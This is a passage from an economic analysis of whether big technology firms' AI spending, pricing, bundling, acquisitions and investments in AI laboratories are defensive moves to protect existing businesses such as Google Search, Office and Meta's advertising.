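Subsidised subscriptions are even weaker evidence of defence, because the challengers offer them too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected. Later that year, three companies gave away paid plans in India within a few months of each other. The start-up Perplexity offered a free year to customers of the telephone company Airtel, Google offered 18 months to customers of Airtel's rival Jio, and OpenAI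 offered a year to anyone who signed up. The three offers were similar, although only Google had a search business to defend. The simplest explanation is that each company wanted to gain users in a huge market before those users had formed habits.

### AI inside search and office software

Incumbents have a stronger advantage in distribution. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) identifies control over how products reach customers as one of four chokepoints that large technology companies could use against smaller AI developers. Google can show AI answers to people using its search engine, and Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to Word and Excel.

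Bundling can let an incumbent beat a better product. Suppose an office worker values Microsoft's assistant at $10 a month and a challenger's at $15. If Microsoft's assistant comes with software the worker needs anyway, the challenger's is worth only $5 more to them, so the challenger can't charge more than $5. This is true even if Microsoft doesn't charge a low price for the whole bundle.

The bundles have tended to cost more than the old software. When Microsoft added Copilot to its personal and family subscriptions in January 2025, it raised the US price by $3 a month. That same month, Google added its Gemini assistant to its office software and raised the standard business plan from $12 to $14 per user. Customers who had been paying another $20 for Gemini saved $18, and those who had not bought it paid $2 more. An incumbent trying to make its market look unprofitable would not normally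 begin by raising prices. These companies were charging everyone a little for AI, which also gave customers less reason to buy a separate subscription.

Microsoft treats AI models more as a complement to its software than it did browsers. In September 2025 it began offering Anthropic's models within Copilot, alongside OpenAI's. Microsoft is evidently willing to let a challenger supply the model as long as people keep working in its software. In 1995, the equivalent would have been including Netscape's Navigator in every copy of Windows. An agent that does people's work without opening Word or Excel would be a closer parallel to Netscape, and Microsoft would have more reason to resist it.

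Bundling is also less powerful than it was in the 1990s, because opening another assistant takes seconds and most are free to try. Courts are also more alert to it. In September 2025, the judge in the US search case barred Google from exclusive contracts for distributing its Gemini app. Even so, people tend to use whatever is in front of them, and Google needs no contract to put an assistant in its own search box.

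### Meta's low prices and open models

Meta has changed how it releases its AI models more than once. From 2023 it released the Llama models with open weights, so anyone could download, run or modify them. In April 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta's new model, Muse Spark, was closed, although the company hoped to open later versions. In July, Meta began charging developers for access to a model for the first time. It has since resumed releasing some open models but keeps its most capable ones closed.

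The table shows the main offers to developers since July 2026. AI companies price text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and charge separately for the text a model receives and the text it produces.

| Model | When offered | Terms (price per million tokens read / written) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | $1.25 / $4.25 |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open weights, small enough for a laptop |
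| Muse Spark 1.3 | By September | $1.25 / $4.25, or $0.10 / $0.20 if Meta may train on the customer's data |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed, $4 / $20 |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open weights |

Meta's July price looked like an attack on the challengers. PYMNTS's *Meta Says Its First Pay-to-Use AI Model Outperforms Google* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promising that the price would be "very aggressive and attractive". Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Meta thinks its newer, cheaper AI is the best way* that it was about a quarter of what the top providers charged. 杨 reports in *Meta加入AI价格战* that Zuckerberg also said other laboratories had very high margins and Meta could provide frontier AI at a lower cost. Roberts and Milgrom's efficient incumbent would want challengers and their investors to believe that its costs were lower.

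But the comparison with top providers made Meta look cheaper than it was, because Muse Spark 1.1 was less capable than their best models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* gives its cost as $0.26 per task on a set of tests of economically useful work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for $0.21. Meta's low price is therefore little evidence of its costs, since a weaker model has to be cheaper to attract customers. Meta charged more when it had a better model. The listing *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) puts Muse Wonder's price for written text at nearly five times that of Muse Spark 1.3, not far below the $25 that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8 in July. Kanchwala (2026), in *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*, reports that Meta reserves a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, for subscribers to its coding service.

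The discount for sharing data has a more ordinary explanation. *The Ads Model for Prompts Vertically Integrates AI* (Tunguz, 2026) describes it as barter, in which developers give Meta data that it would otherwise have to buy from specialist suppliers. A challenger could make the same trade for the same reason.

Open weights fit the theory of complements better than Meta's paid models do. Cheap AI helps people and businesses make more to post on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta sells advertising. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to give models away because selling access to them was not its business. If Meta mainly wants AI to be cheap, it should also welcome free models from others. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models, though he also wanted American ones to be the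 best in the world. Earlier Llama licences were less generous to the largest rivals, and from 2023 they required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission to use the models.

Nolan suggests that Meta may have returned to open models to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. A company gives up little revenue by openly releasing a model that few customers would pay much for. Once it has a model worth selling, releasing it openly would displace its own sales, which is the replacement effect again. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote one critic, Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future, who supports open models but said that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's.

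Whatever the motive, an open release avoids the main weakness of limit pricing, which is that the incumbent can raise its price later. Meta can't take back a model that people have downloaded, so a challenger planning to sell one of the same quality knows that customers will always be able to run Meta's for the cost of the computers. But the effect fades within months as better models appear, and one release doesn't commit Meta to another.

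Meta released Muse Spark Open three days after the closed Muse Wonder. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, calling it the most capable American open-weight model to date. The model competes most directly with the free Chinese models and with small laboratories whose best model is no better. OpenAI and Anthropic can still charge for better models, so Meta's free releases give them another reason to stay ahead.

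## Buying or funding the challenger

An incumbent that can buy a challenger's innovation may not need to develop its own. Salant argued that if the winner of Gilbert and Newbery's bidding contest can resell the innovation, the firm that can develop the product more cheaply always wins, and the incumbent never develops a product merely to keep it from a challenger.

### Selling instead of racing

In the example used earlier, the incumbent earns 120 a year if it owns both the old product and the new one. If a challenger owns the new product, the incumbent earns 40 and the challenger 50. If the challenger develops it first, the incumbent would pay up to 80 a year for it and the challenger would accept anything above 50, so they might agree on 65. Winning the race is then worth 65 to the challenger, which can sell the product for that much, and 65 to the incumbent, which would otherwise pay that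 price. The two firms value winning equally whatever price they agree on, so the one with the lower development cost can outbid the other.

In Salant's version, customers still face a monopolist, but it may be the challenger. The challenger could instead buy the incumbent's business for between 40 and 70 and earn the same 120.

The prospect of a sale also attracts challengers. If the product costs 60 a year to develop but would earn only 50 from customers, a start-up might still develop it to earn 65 from the incumbent. An incumbent that buys one challenger may therefore face another the following year.

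Antitrust law can block an incumbent from buying a challenger, because much of the incumbent's gain comes from avoiding competition. Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel (2024) note in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* that authorities hardly ever challenge purchases of start-ups. An attempt by Microsoft or Google to buy all of OpenAI would get much closer scrutiny.

The two sides may also disagree about what the challenger is worth. If the challenger expects to earn 90 a year, it will refuse the incumbent's offer of 80, even if the incumbent thinks the challenger will earn only 50. Such disagreements are likely in AI. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. An owner who foresaw that rise would have turned down any price that looked sensible to a buyer in March 2025.

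Some challengers don't want to sell. OpenAI's founders wanted a laboratory outside Google's control, and they put a non-profit in charge. In February 2025, OpenAI's board refused a $97.4 billion offer from a group led by Elon Musk and said the company was not for sale.

### Buying a product to close it

An incumbent may also buy a product only to stop its development. Suppose the new product in the example is unfinished, and finishing it would cost 25 a year. The challenger would finish it because it could earn 50, but the incumbent would not, because the product would add only 20 to its profit. Keeping the project from the challenger would still be worth 60 to the incumbent, and the challenger would accept anything above 25. The incumbent therefore buys the project because of the efficiency effect and then abandons it because of the replacement effect.

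In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for such purchases among drug companies. One of their examples is Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for infantile spasms. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it.

The researchers followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across about 25 years, including after a project changed owners. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project in the same treatment category that worked by the same mechanism. Development was 23.4% less likely to continue after an overlapping purchase than after a non-overlapping one. Before the purchase, the two groups did not differ significantly. The effect was concentrated among buyers that had the most profit to protect because they had few competitors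 or their own patents had a long time left.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested less sinister explanations. The result held even for companies with only one drug, which suggests that buyers were not just keeping a company's best projects and dropping the rest. Nor did buyers seem to mainly want the scientists, since only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive than before. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the value at which buyers had to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, while other purchases did not.

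"Killer Acquisitions" conservatively estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the drug-company acquisitions in its sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were made to shut down a potential competitor's project. The overall effect of these purchases on society is unclear, because the hope of selling to an incumbent also encourages companies to start new drug projects.

An AI company would gain less from buying a rival and closing its model than a drug company would from buying a rival and dropping its drug. In the researchers' theory, the motive for such purchases weakens as the number of competitors grows, and the AI market already has several. A patent also stops others from making the same drug, whereas AI researchers who dislike a takeover can leave and train another model.

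### Instagram

Facebook, now Meta, agreed in April 2012 to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion, twice what investors had recently valued it at. Instagram had 13 employees and no plan to make money, but it had about 35 million users and worked far better on phones than Facebook did.

The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and the messaging app WhatsApp. A 2024 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted many of Mark Zuckerberg's emails from the time. In February 2012 Zuckerberg told his finance chief that buying Instagram and similar start-ups would both "neutralize a potential competitor" and improve Facebook. He expected Facebook to copy their features within two years anyway, and wrote that "what we're really buying is time". He thought no new rival could reach Instagram's size for a year or more, and that by then Facebook would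 offer the same features to far more people.

Facebook's purchase of Instagram ended a race, with Facebook dropping the photo app it had been developing, Facebook Camera. After the deal, Zuckerberg advised cancelling it and several other projects, according to messages quoted in the FTC's trial slides. Closing Instagram would have sent its users looking for a replacement. When an executive warned in March 2012 that neglecting Instagram would give a newcomer an opening, Zuckerberg replied that he would keep it running as "insurance". The FTC chose these messages to win its case, but they are consistent with the longer emails in the court's opinion.

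Meta later spent billions of dollars on Instagram and added dozens of features. But the replacement effect persisted, because some of the time people spent on Instagram was time they would have spent on Facebook. In a 2018 email, Zuckerberg worried that Instagram's growth might be causing "network collapse" at Facebook, which made more money. The FTC presented evidence that Meta had held back Instagram's growth to protect Facebook, and that it had put more advertisements on Instagram over the objections of co-founder Kevin Systrom.

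Meta bought WhatsApp in 2014 for about $19 billion. Its executives feared that WhatsApp would grow into a social network, or that Google would buy it and turn it into one. The FTC calculated that Meta had overpaid by $10.9 billion, based on a valuation accountants made the following year. Some of that premium may have been defensive, since a company secure from rivals would not pay to keep WhatsApp away from Google. But buyers also pay premiums for growth they expect to create themselves. Meta replied that WhatsApp's founders had no plans for a social network and strongly disliked advertising.

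Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025 without deciding whether either purchase had been anticompetitive. The court held that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, not in 2012. It found that Facebook and Instagram now compete with TikTok and YouTube, which made Meta's market share too small for a monopoly. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the FTC was asking an appeals court to reinstate the case.

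The ruling therefore leaves the question of motive open. At the trial, Zuckerberg played down the emails, saying he wrote them early on and that they did not capture everything that interested him about Instagram (Fortune, 2025). Emails written before a purchase are usually better evidence of its purpose than testimony given 13 years later. In these emails, Zuckerberg mentioned both defence and product improvement, but they don't show how much Facebook would have paid for the improvement alone.

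### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI also began with worry about a competitor. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates about Google's lead in AI. The email became public in 2024 through the US search case against Google. Scott had at first dismissed the leading laboratories' work as competing game-playing stunts. He changed his mind after looking at Google's language models, one of which had taken Microsoft about six months to reproduce because its computers were inadequate. He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the next month.

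Microsoft's fear was partly about existing products. Scott remarked on how good Gmail's automatic completion had become, and Gmail competes with Microsoft's own email service. But Microsoft also wanted to sell AI through its growing cloud business, and falling behind Google would have hurt that business even if Windows and Office faced no threat. Scott's email is strong evidence that rivalry with Google drove the investment, but weaker evidence that Microsoft invested to protect profits from its older products.

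In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and gained the right to use its models in Microsoft products. Its total investment reached about $13 billion. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a stake of about 27%, then worth around $135 billion. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in July that Microsoft no longer had exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products.

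A stake in a challenger can compensate an incumbent for some of what the challenger takes from it. In the example, the incumbent loses 60 a year if the challenger succeeds, while the challenger earns 50. A 27% stake would bring in 13.5, which covers less than a quarter of the loss. Even the challenger's entire profit would not cover it, because customers gain part of what the incumbent loses. The stake brings in much more if the challenger also makes money in new markets. If the challenger earned 300, the same 27% would bring in 81, and the incumbent would be better off than before.

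Microsoft's position looks more like the second case, although most of the money so far has come from selling services to OpenAI. Microsoft's revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) put it at $10 billion in the following quarter. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, and more than its revenue from Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices combined. Microsoft does not disclose its margins on this business, so its profit from it is unknown.

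The investment has also exposed Microsoft to a new risk. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, cites an analysis that traces about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. OpenAI's success would offset some of Microsoft's losses if AI agents replaced office software, but if OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft would lose its largest AI customer and much of the value of its stake at the same time.

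### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon committed $4 billion to Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024, when it became Anthropic's primary cloud and training partner. Grogan writes that Amazon's stake had a reported value of $60.6 billion by February 2026. This figure came from Amazon's own valuation models because Anthropic's shares had no market price.

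Google began investing in Anthropic in early 2023 and had put in about $3 billion by early 2025. Legal filings made public that year showed that it owned 14% of the company, could not own more than 15%, and had no voting rights or board seat. Google could share in Anthropic's profits but could not make Anthropic slow down or stay out of Google's markets. In its antitrust case over Google's search business, the US Justice Department at first wanted the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but it dropped the idea in March 2025 after Anthropic objected that a forced sale would hurt it.

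Google and Amazon have different interests to protect in funding Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude competes directly with Google's Gemini, so Google's stake pays off if its own models fall behind. Amazon has more to gain from Anthropic as a customer, because Anthropic uses Amazon's data centres and Trainium chips. Amazon might have made much the same investment even if its online shop and existing cloud business had not been under threat.

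When a cloud company invests in an AI laboratory, some of the money comes back as sales. Suppose it invests $10 million and the laboratory spends $8 million of that on the company's computing services. If those services cost $5 million to provide, the company has spent a net $7 million on shares priced at $10 million. This makes investing cheaper for a cloud company than for an ordinary investor, at least while it has spare computing capacity.

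Grogan goes further and argues that the arrangement rewarded high spending on computers and inflated the laboratories' valuations. In Grogan's view, it was already collapsing in March 2026. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI has grown quickly since then, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse. But this growth doesn't settle the argument, because a laboratory can pay its cloud bill with money from investors as well as customers.

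### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

Incumbents have also hired a start-up's leading people and paid for its technology without buying the whole company. The payment figures for the first three companies in this table are press estimates.

| Start-up | Deal | Payment | What the incumbent got | What the start-up did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | Most of the staff and a non-exclusive licence | Moved from a consumer chatbot to business software |
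| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | The chief executive, much of the team and a licence | Stopped developing its own general-purpose models |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders, some researchers and a non-exclusive licence | Kept its chatbot app but relied more on other companies' models |
| Scale AI | Meta, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49% of the company without votes, and its chief executive | Continued selling training data but lost business from Meta's rivals |

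These deals close faster than an ordinary purchase and give regulators less to object to, because the start-up still exists. Britain's competition authority still decided in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, although it cleared the deal. The deals also rescued some investors. Inflection and Adept had raised large sums but were struggling to pay for the computers they needed to keep up.

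An incumbent may pay for a team partly to keep it away from a rival. Suppose a group of researchers would add 5 to Google's profit. At Meta they would add 8 to Meta's profit and cost Google 6. Google would pay up to 11 for them and Meta only 8, although they would be more productive at Meta. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) calls this "talent hoarding" and finds that it can occur only when there are at least two incumbents. Adding more incumbents can at first make it more common, whereas a killer acquisition is most attractive to a firm with no competitors. Talent hoarding is most likely when a firm can spot an exceptional team before its rivals do.

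That model concerns start-ups that would not themselves have competed with the incumbent. Scale AI fits best, because it supplied data to AI developers and did not sell a leading model of its own. Inflection and Character.AI had chatbots that competed with the buyers' products.

The buyers gave important jobs to people they hired through these deals. This does not look much like hoarding, since an incumbent that only wanted to keep researchers from its rivals would not have needed to give them such jobs. Google made Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer one of the technical leaders of Gemini. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, became Meta's head of AI, and his group produced the Muse models. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI and later of a team building its own advanced models.

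### Fewer competitors or faster ones

The hazard rates used earlier to compare research efforts, which measure the chance of discovery, can also show how buying a challenger or taking a stake in it affects the speed of a race. Suppose an incumbent has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year and a challenger 0.1, so the average wait for the first success is 3.3 years. If the incumbent buys the challenger and closes its project, the average wait rises to five years. If it keeps the project going at the same pace, the wait stays at 3.3 years.

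A minority stake affects the speed of the race in two opposing ways. In the earlier example, an incumbent with a 27% share of the challenger gains 66.5 by winning instead of 80, so it has less reason to hurry. But the challenger can spend the investment on research. If this doubled the challenger's hazard rate to 0.2 while the incumbent's fell to 0.17, the average wait would drop to 2.7 years. The stake would slow the race only if the incumbent's rate fell by more than the challenger's rose.

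Nothing suggests that the incumbents have cut back that far. Google has kept developing Gemini while owning part of Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft have released their own models. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so it now has stakes in two competing laboratories as well as its own research. These investments have probably sped up the race.

The effect of these investments depends on whether the laboratories could have raised the money elsewhere. In 2019, few investors would have given $1 billion to a laboratory with almost no revenue, and Microsoft could offer computers as well as cash. OpenAI used Microsoft's machines to train the models behind ChatGPT, which became the main threat to Google's search engine. Microsoft's attempt to catch up with Google thus gave Google a reason to spend more on its own defence. By contrast, Anthropic could raise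 $30 billion in a single funding round in February 2026. Another billion from Google or Amazon would have sped it up much less, though access to their chips still mattered.

Full purchases have not reliably reduced the number of competitors either. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, but a new rival appeared the following year. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that if somebody was going to build advanced AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and that December they founded OpenAI with several others. The later hiring deals did end Inflection's and Adept's efforts to build the best general-purpose models, but both companies were already falling behind, and their researchers went to companies with far more computing power.

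## How much of current AI spending is defensive

Company accounts do not give the motive for a purchase. Alphabet reports what it spends on servers and data centres, but not what it would have spent if Google Search could not lose users. Any estimate of defensive spending therefore depends on indirect evidence, such as what executives say, what the spending earns, how spending differs between companies with more and less to lose, and how much business Google Search is losing.

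*Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts the large data-centre owners' spending at $2 trillion over two years. If only a tenth of that were defensive, it would still come to $200 billion.

### What executives say the money is for

In July 2024, Sundar Pichai told investors that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He explained that if Google built too much, it could use the equipment elsewhere in the company, whereas falling behind in AI would do much more harm. Davies's firm, which keeps 90 by investing and 50 by not investing, would reason the same way. But so would a company that had no existing business to protect and expected a boom in demand. Pichai did not say whether Google would lose existing search profit or future cloud sales by underinvesting.

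On a podcast in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate for Meta, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive sooner than Meta had planned for, leaving it badly placed in what he considered the most important new technology. This is a fear of missing a new market, which the founders of OpenAI could also have expressed. Meta's advertising profits pay for the spending, but that doesn't mean Meta is spending to protect them.

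More recent statements emphasise growth. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, listed four uses for the year's capital expenditure: developing frontier models, improving Google's own services for users and advertisers, meeting demand from cloud customers, and funding other ventures such as Waymo's self-driving cars. An analyst asked Pichai what kept him up at night, and he said computing capacity, citing shortages of power, land and equipment. When another asked whether the Gemini app was taking activity away from Search, Pichai said Google had seen no evidence of that.

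Pichai's account of how Google divides up scarce computers is more useful, because it describes a choice that cost the company money. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), he said Google starts with what its researchers need to train frontier models, and then plans for Search, YouTube and Google Cloud. He also said cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. Google therefore kept computers that customers would have paid to use, so its managers must have thought its own use was worth at least as much as the lost sales. That value could include protecting search, and it also includes attracting more cloud customers later with better Gemini models.

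All these remarks were made to investors, who prefer to hear about growth, so a chief executive would have reason not to say that the company was spending $200 billion a year to avoid shrinking. Google had the opposite incentive in court in 2025, when it argued against being broken up and stressed how much competition it faced from AI companies. Private emails like those about Instagram and OpenAI would be more revealing, but none about the 2026 budgets have become public.

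### Alphabet's results in the third quarter of 2026

Alphabet's capex reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier. Capex was 40% of revenue, compared with 23% a year before, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. It exceeded the operating income of Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, by about $12 billion. Free cash flow, the cash from operations minus capex, was negative $9.1 billion. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by selling notes and $12.4 billion by selling shares during the quarter, and bought back no stock.

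Google's negative free cash flow is weak evidence that it is borrowing and building to survive. Changes in items such as inventory, unpaid customer bills and taxes used up $17.4 billion of cash, whereas a year earlier they had added $3.8 billion. Without that swing, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $12 billion, with the same capex. Some of the inventory is also probably for customers, since Google now sells complete systems built around its TPU chips.

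The division of revenue is better evidence of motive. Search revenue rose 12% to $63.4 billion and cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion, while AI Mode earned less per query than ordinary search. A company secure from rivals would normally have little reason to move users from ordinary search to a product that earns less.

The strength of this argument depends on where the AI Mode queries come from. Suppose an ordinary query earns Google 10 cents and an AI Mode query earns 6, and that out of 100 AI Mode queries, 60 are additional and 40 replace ordinary ones. If Google could not lose users, AI Mode would bring in $6 and cost it $4 of ordinary search revenue, a gain of $2. Now suppose that without AI Mode, 30 of those 40 ordinary queries would have gone to ChatGPT. Google would have kept only $1 of the $4, so the gain from AI Mode is $5. The threat from ChatGPT accounts for $3 of that gain.

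If answering the 100 queries costs an extra $3, Google would launch AI Mode only if it were threatened. If it costs $1, Google would launch it either way. The less AI Mode earns and the more it costs to run, the harder it is to justify without the threat. However, Pichai (2026) reported in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that an AI Mode response cost less than at any time since the launch.

Revenue per query can also be misleading. Alphabet said in February that a significant portion of AI Mode queries led to a follow-up question. If someone asks three questions that earn 4 cents each instead of one that earns 10 cents, Google earns less per query but more from that person. Philipp Schindler said that most AI Mode queries are additional and that AI Mode held back search revenue. Both may be true, but a purely additional query can't reduce revenue, however little it earns. If AI Mode did hold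 back search revenue, some of its queries must have replaced ordinary ones.

The loss so far seems small compared with capital spending. Duane Forrester's *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) examined the fall in search growth from 17% to 12% between the second and third quarters. Forrester is a search specialist whose company measures how often brands appear in AI answers, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Schindler attributed the slowdown to exchange rates, a pullback by some Asian retailers, the end of the football World Cup, and AI Mode, and he called exchange rates the largest factor. Forrester estimated from Alphabet's published figures that exchange rates explained one or two of the five percentage points.

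That leaves three or four points for everything else. Each point of growth is about $570 million a quarter, so even if AI Mode caused all of the remainder, it cost Google roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Forrester's more important observation is that the other causes should fade, while AI Mode's effect will grow with its use until its ads earn more.

Google Cloud's results suggest customer demand that would exist even if AI did not threaten Google's search business. Its backlog, the value of signed contracts not yet fulfilled, grew from $240 billion to $567.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

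The timing also supports this explanation. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but Alphabet's capex barely changed the following year, at about $32 billion. It rose to about $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025, and Alphabet forecasts about $200 billion for 2026. Data centres take time to plan, which could explain some of the delay. Still, Google Cloud's revenue and orders doubled between 2025 and 2026, and the threat to search did not obviously grow as much.

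Customer contracts don't cover everything Alphabet has promised to buy, though. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, along with $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have yet to begin. The commitments include video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity, and they run for different periods from the customer contracts, so the totals are not directly comparable. But Alphabet is clearly counting on its own products, or customers who haven't signed yet, to use a great deal of computing capacity.

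Cloud profits may also look better now than they will later. Alphabet spreads the cost of a server over several years, and in the third quarter it recorded only $8.4 billion of depreciation on its property and equipment, about a sixth of its capex. Some large customers, including Anthropic, are AI laboratories that rely on investors' money. If those investors stopped funding them, much of the new capacity could prove a mistake. The spending would still not have been defensive, because Google built the capacity hoping to rent it out.

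The cost of training Gemini is the hardest to classify. In remarks published by Alphabet, Ashkenazi described Google's frontier models as a foundational layer that supports the entire company. Suppose a new model costs 10 to train and would bring in 12 from cloud customers alone. Google would train it even if search were safe, so none of the 10 is defensive, although the model also protects search. If the model would bring in only 8 from cloud customers and no other new revenue, Google would train it only because of the threat to search, and all 10 would be defensive. A small change in expected cloud sales can therefore move the whole cost from one category to the other.

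### Companies with different amounts to lose

If defence drove most AI spending, companies with more legacy profit under threat should spend more, after allowing for what they sell to outside customers. The table compares the five incumbents using their accounts for 2025, the last full year that all of them have reported. Microsoft's capex includes equipment it leases, and Apple's figures are for its financial year, which ended in September.

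| Company | Capex | Capex as a share of revenue | Main revenue that AI could threaten | Cloud sales to outside customers, including AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $91 billion | 23% | About $225 billion from search advertising | $59 billion |
| Microsoft | About $118 billion | 39% | About $130 billion from office and business software, including LinkedIn | More than $75 billion from Azure in the year to June |
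| Amazon | About $130 billion | 18% | About $69 billion from advertising, mostly in its shop | $129 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | 36% | About $196 billion from advertising | Almost none |
| Apple | $13 billion | 3% | About $109 billion from services, and iPhone sales | None |

Alphabet's capex has risen fastest since then. It spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Alphabet expects another significant increase in 2027, according to *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026).

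Amazon had the highest capital spending in 2025, although AI posed the least obvious threat to its older products. It also had the largest cloud business, which suggests that capital spending follows cloud sales more closely than it follows the threat to older products. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment, so not all of it is for AI.

Meta is the firm most likely to have a large defensive share in its AI spending. It spent more than a third of its revenue on capex and had almost no outside customers for its computers. But better selection of posts and advertisements would raise its revenue even if Facebook and Instagram were safe from competitors, and Zuckerberg's hopes for superintelligence are another reason to invest. Meta's accounts don't show how much of the spending was for each purpose.

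Apple has spent very little on AI, although it had a great deal to lose. Google pays Apple for searches in the Safari browser, and these payments are part of Apple's services revenue. The Information's *How Apple Got Caught Up in Google Search Ads Slowdown* reported that Google's weaker growth in search advertising also held back that revenue. Apple has not tried to match the other companies' data centres. In early 2026 Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini, and press reports put the price at about $1 billion a year.

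If those reports are right, Apple found a cheap way to protect its phone business because Google was willing to supply a model without taking over Apple's relationship with its customers. Alphabet can't defend Google Search by paying OpenAI in the same way, since OpenAI wants those users for itself. How much a company must spend therefore depends both on its exposure and on whether another company will sell it what it needs.

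This comparison can't produce a reliable percentage because it covers only five companies, which differ in many other ways. It also misses defensive spending outside capex. Google paid other companies $26.3 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers, and much of that money was meant to keep rivals from becoming the default. Researchers' salaries and free subscriptions don't appear in capex either.

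### How much business search has lost

An incumbent's current losses give some idea of how much profit its managers could reasonably think was at risk. They don't measure its motive directly, because a firm can invest defensively before it loses any customers.

An early warning came in May 2025, when Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that searches in Safari had fallen the previous month for the first time. He attributed the drop to people using AI. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% that day. Google responded that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both statements could be true, because iPhone owners can also search through Google's app or Chrome.

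Google's more recent figures show growth in usage. In October 2026 Pichai said that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users by July. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports the Gemini app's growth over a year. However, Google chooses which figures to publish, and follow-up questions add to the query count. People can also use both Gemini and ChatGPT on the same day.

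Advertisers pay for clicks, which are harder to inflate in this way. Paid clicks on Google's own services rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, as Rijo reported from the filing. The average price of a click rose 4% in both periods, so the slowdown in search revenue came mainly from clicks, not prices. These figures also include clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store, so they don't isolate web search.

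Google's business of placing advertisements on other companies' sites and apps is doing worse. It showed 14% fewer advertisements, although their average price rose 14%. People who get a written answer from an AI system have less reason to visit the websites that carry these advertisements, though that is probably not the only cause of the decline. This business is much smaller than search.

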